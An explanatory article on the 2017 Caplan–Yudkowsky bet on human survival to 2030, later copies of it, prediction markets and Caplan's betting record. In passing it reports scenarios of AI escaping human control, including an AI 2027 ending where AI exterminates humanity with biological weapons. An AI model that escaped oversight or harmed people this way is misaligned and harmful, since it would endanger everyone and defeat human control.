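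The closest thing to an estimate of Yudkowsky's probability of doom by 2030 comes from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. A LessWrong commenter reported that Yudkowsky had bet there on AI wiping out humanity by 2030, at prices of up to 40%. In an ordinary market, someone who buys at 40% and plans to hold the bet until it resolves thinks the chance is at least that high. But a LessWrong user called scrooge mcduck argues that prices in Manifold's extinction markets behave more like opinion polls, because anyone who bet on extinction would be dead if they won. Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, but nobody does that on Manifold, so a trader can profit from such a bet only by selling it at a higher price before the deadline. Traders may also bet just to make a point. The 40% is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky took doom by 2030 seriously, but weak evidence of his exact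 probability.

The commenter combined the Manifold bets with the remarks of 2021 to 2023 and estimated a median of 2029 for AGI, with very wide uncertainty. The evidence supports a later date. A 40% chance of doom by 2030 means doom by then was less likely than not, and the remark about growing up suggests the mid-2030s. The MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote in 2025 is even less specific, allowing for anything from a year or two to around two decades.

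## How has the bet been used since, and where does it stand?

In April 2022, five years after the bet was made, the 80,000 Hours podcast released an interview with Caplan. Many of its listeners are effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Caplan what he would like to bet against that community. Caplan replied that he had already made one "huge" bet, with Yudkowsky. He no longer remembered the odds, but said they "might be just like two-to-one" and were less good than they seemed because he had prepaid. He was surer that the bet meant Yudkowsky was "quite confident" of a hostile AI scenario by 1 January 2030, rather than in a thousand years.

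Caplan treated the bet as a sign that Yudkowsky believed doom was near, leaving out Yudkowsky's warning that it did not necessarily express a strong view. Cotra had drawn a similar conclusion seven months earlier, after misreading the odds.

The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet resembles the 1980 bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, which also set an optimistic economist against someone predicting disaster. Simon thought resources would stay plentiful, while Ehrlich, a biologist, expected scarcity. They bet on whether the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise by 1990. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But Ehrlich could have won and collected publicly, whereas no one would be left to see Yudkowsky win. Changes in metal prices also show how far off a forecast was, while Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet has only two outcomes.

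### Copies of the bet

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet on the same model. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He decided to raise money for that cause by betting with someone who was very worried about AI. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

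Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization Grilo chooses. Grilo estimated that the money would otherwise have earned about 5% a year after inflation in shares, so he would gain from the bet if he received at least 60% of the promised sum, and he expected to receive about 90%.

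In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet, this time with Caplan, on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted in 2017. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan wrote that despite Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples", nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him "until now". But in the spring of 2024, while arranging the bet with Grilo, Colbourn said he had tried to interest Caplan "to no avail", and Grilo offered to pass on Caplan's email address. Caplan may never have seen the earlier approach, or may not have counted it because Colbourn was then offering a five-year bet.

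Pessimists willing to bet seem rare. Several readers of Grilo's post also offered to bet against Colbourn, some for $10,000, and none offered to bet on his side.

| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year made | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Paid in advance | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
| Owed if people survive, before inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| Deadline | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
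| Real interest rate | 5.5% | About 21% | About 20% |
| Chance of doom above which the bet pays, at a 5% real discount rate | 6% | 40% | 40% |

Each interest rate depends on how long the borrower has to double the money. Yudkowsky had 13 years, while Colbourn had less than four in both bets. Few people would take an ordinary loan at 20% above inflation, so Colbourn's bets are better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's.

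Colbourn, however, told Grilo's readers that he could not get bank loans because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. One reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, called the bet a bad one by Colbourn's own standards, because Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that his main motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is".

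The bet is still some evidence of Colbourn's beliefs despite that motive. He agreed to pay at least €5,000 more than under Stein-Perlman's loan to get the publicity, but only if people survive. That extra money would matter much less to someone who really expects doom than to someone who is pretending. Another reader objected that when people make losing bets for publicity, it becomes harder to infer beliefs from bets in general. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He put the chance that doom would cancel the debt at about 50%, and thought his investments would more than double if it didn't. The $250 bet with Caplan is weaker evidence, since the publicity alone could be worth that much to a campaigner.

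Yudkowsky was among the doubters. In a related exchange, one reader agreed with him that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he locked away the money for the repayment. Colbourn replied that he planned to hold back only about half, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting beyond five years.

### Should pessimists borrow or trade?

Colbourn comes close to being the kind of doomer Caplan said he had never met, one who borrows heavily. He already had a loan against his cryptocurrency in 2024, and had offered on X to take up to $250,000 on prepaid terms, though he had found only one taker, for about $30. But he wanted the money to prevent doom rather than to enjoy himself.

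For most people who worry about AI, massive borrowing would make no sense even by their own estimates of the risk. In September 2026 an Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension. A 10% chance of dying before 2030 makes money saved until then worth 10% less. Over the three and a quarter years that remained, that is equivalent to a fee of about 3% a year. It might change a close decision about a pension, but it cannot justify running up credit card debt.

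The same goes for nuclear war. Caplan told Wiblin that it was obviously more worrying than hostile AI, and that in the month after Russia invaded Ukraine he thought it 100 times as likely as usual, though this was still 100 times a low rate. He had no reason to remortgage his house over it, and nobody would conclude that he was insincere because he didn't. People who feared nuclear war during the Cold War could campaign against it and still save for retirement. Caplan's test works only against pessimists who think doom is both very likely and very close, and who can borrow on reasonable terms.

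In 2026, Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason University, made a related demand that people who worry about AI turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that these people had mostly advised him to buy. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and to take a job at Anthropic that paid partly in stock, which he didn't do but would have profited from. Some recommended options that pay only if the stock market rises sharply.

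Yglesias split the worriers' position into two claims, that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. The second claim matters for government policy, but the first matters most to an investor, so people who put the risk of extinction at 5% and at 85% can hold the same shares. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that the position looked so much like optimism about AI.

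His reply is convincing about shares. Betting against the stock market makes sense for someone who fears extinction only if prices fall early enough to leave time to spend the profit. If AI companies thrive until the day everyone dies, a pessimist would lose money by betting against them and would at least be richer in the meantime by buying their shares. The demand that pessimists borrow money is harder to dismiss, because borrowing lets them spend sooner whatever happens to share prices.

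### What would survival show?

If people are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, Caplan will win, but how strongly this favours his forecast over a rival's depends on the probability of doom the rival gave. Survival is twice as likely under a 0% forecast of doom as under a 50% forecast, so it favours the 0% forecast by a factor of two. In general, survival favours a 0% forecast over a forecast of *p* by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p*).

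| Chance of doom by 2030 | Factor by which survival favours someone who said 0% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 19% | 1.23 |
| 40% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

Suppose an onlooker finds a 0% forecast and a 50% forecast of extinction by 2030 equally credible. If humanity survives, the onlooker should give the 0% forecast about a 67% chance of being right. If the other forecast had been 10%, the figure would rise only from 50% to 53%. Survival would be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain doom by 2030, but Yudkowsky never made one. The 19% in the table is the crude estimate from his planning horizon of 2016, and 40% is the highest price at which he reportedly bet on extinction by 2030.

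Only Caplan can ever be seen to win, which limits what people can learn from his record. If he made the same bet with 100 pessimists, he would end up with either 100 more wins or no record at all. Because all the bets would depend on the same event, 100 wins would be no better evidence than one.

Because the bet has a fixed end date, a pessimist could also lose it by being only a few months off. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the passage, which sets the attack in mid-2030, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In that scenario, Caplan would win the bet in January, a few months before the attack.

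Yudkowsky's central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, everyone will die. If nobody has built it by 2030, humanity's survival won't have tested that claim. A better test would be whether people are still alive once very capable AI exists. In one play-money prediction market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong in those circumstances. The market measures automation by the fall in human workers' share of world output. At one point, traders put the chance that he would admit it at 34%. Such a world would be strong evidence against him if the machines doing the work were smarter than people, but if they were only cheaper, he could reply that the dangerous kind had not yet been built.

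Caplan has since made a bet that covers more of these possibilities. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if real world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Caplan is the judge, and must count production by AI systems that have escaped human control, even in outer space. He could therefore lose this bet but win the one with Yudkowsky if AI took over and left people alive. Karnofsky couldn't collect if humanity went extinct, because he wasn't paid in advance.

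### The position in December 2026

The bet is still open, with just over three years to run. Caplan's announcement, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, ties the $200 to the CPI but doesn't name a version of the index or a starting month. The main index rose by about a third between January 2017 and the end of 2025, which brings the debt to about $267. If prices have risen 2% to 4% since then, Yudkowsky would now owe between $272 and $278. That is already more than the $259 he would have owed in 2030 if inflation had averaged 2%.

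Forecasts of extinction by 2030 vary with the wording of the question. A September 2024 snapshot of the Manifold page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Traders put the chance at 7% in one and 12% in the other. The second was due to be cancelled in 2027 with no winner, so its traders could not have been paid for being right about 2030. Neither price is a reliable probability, and both predate two years of rapid progress in AI.

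In September 2026 the 2030 date became a subject of public debate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes his explanation on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that the belief was sincere and estimated the chance of this happening "within the next decade" at more than 10%.

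Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years ending in 2036. The Irish Times headline two weeks later, a 10% chance by 2030, matches Hubinger's number and Coxon's date. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, the chance before the bet's deadline would be only about 3%. He didn't say whether he expects more of the danger early or late.

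In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded to Coxon's appearance on Cooper's television programme. He accepted that Coxon could report what people at the two companies believed, but doubted that their expertise extended to how the wider world works. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human. He thought Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made the best attempt in their 2025 book, but found it unconvincing. He also blamed a decade of such warnings for drawing investment to the companies that the warnings were about.

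Marcus's argument about killing every last person matters to the bet because Caplan wins if anyone is left on the surface, but it is no reassurance about a catastrophe that kills most people. With three years left, someone who discounts future money at 5% a year would have to put the probability of doom at a little over 40% to gain from even-money terms. The numbers in the September dispute are far below that, so Hubinger could be right to be alarmed and still have good reason to turn Caplan down.

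One prominent worrier, Scott Alexander, did offer to stake money that autumn, but on a public debate with Pinker. Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Pinker declined the debate, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth.

### Caplan's record since 2017

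Caplan announced on Econlib that he had won all 20 of his settled bets, and in 2020 he reported a 21st win, after Elizabeth Warren failed to win a place on the Democratic ticket. He told Wiblin in 2022 that he had won 23 out of 23, when he would have expected to win about 18. He barely won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union by a certain date, because Britain left about a month after it. Some people thought he should have paid up after the 2016 referendum, but he held to the wording, under which an advisory vote did not count as leaving.

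Readers of *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, pointed out that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has refused, and that he usually bets on things staying roughly as they are. His bet with Yudkowsky fits that pattern, but a bet about AI's abilities has gone badly for him.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett paid in advance, and Caplan does the grading. A reader warned that anyone who relied on such a base rate would be right more than 95% of the time but miss every transformative technology.

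Within three months OpenAI had released GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it 66 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on. Caplan gave it 73 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He refused to concede the bet because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen the answers, he then gave it an exam for a new course. It got another A, with the top score, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

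The result matters for the older bet because Caplan's case against doom in 2016 also began with base rates. He expected humanity to survive until 2030 because he thought AI would probably develop slowly and would probably not kill everyone if it did develop. GPT-4 weakened the first reason but not the second. When he bet with Colbourn in 2026, he acknowledged the faster progress and said it should make doomers more confident of beating him, but he still scoffed at the idea of extinction.

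Caplan's first recorded loss may be a bet on global warming. He bet the economist Yoram Bauman, at three-to-one odds in his favour, that a pause in warming would continue, and told Wiblin that he would not make the bet again. In July 2025 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. He intends to wait until the end before admitting defeat. The Metaculus question, like the bet with Yudkowsky, closes on 1 January 2030.
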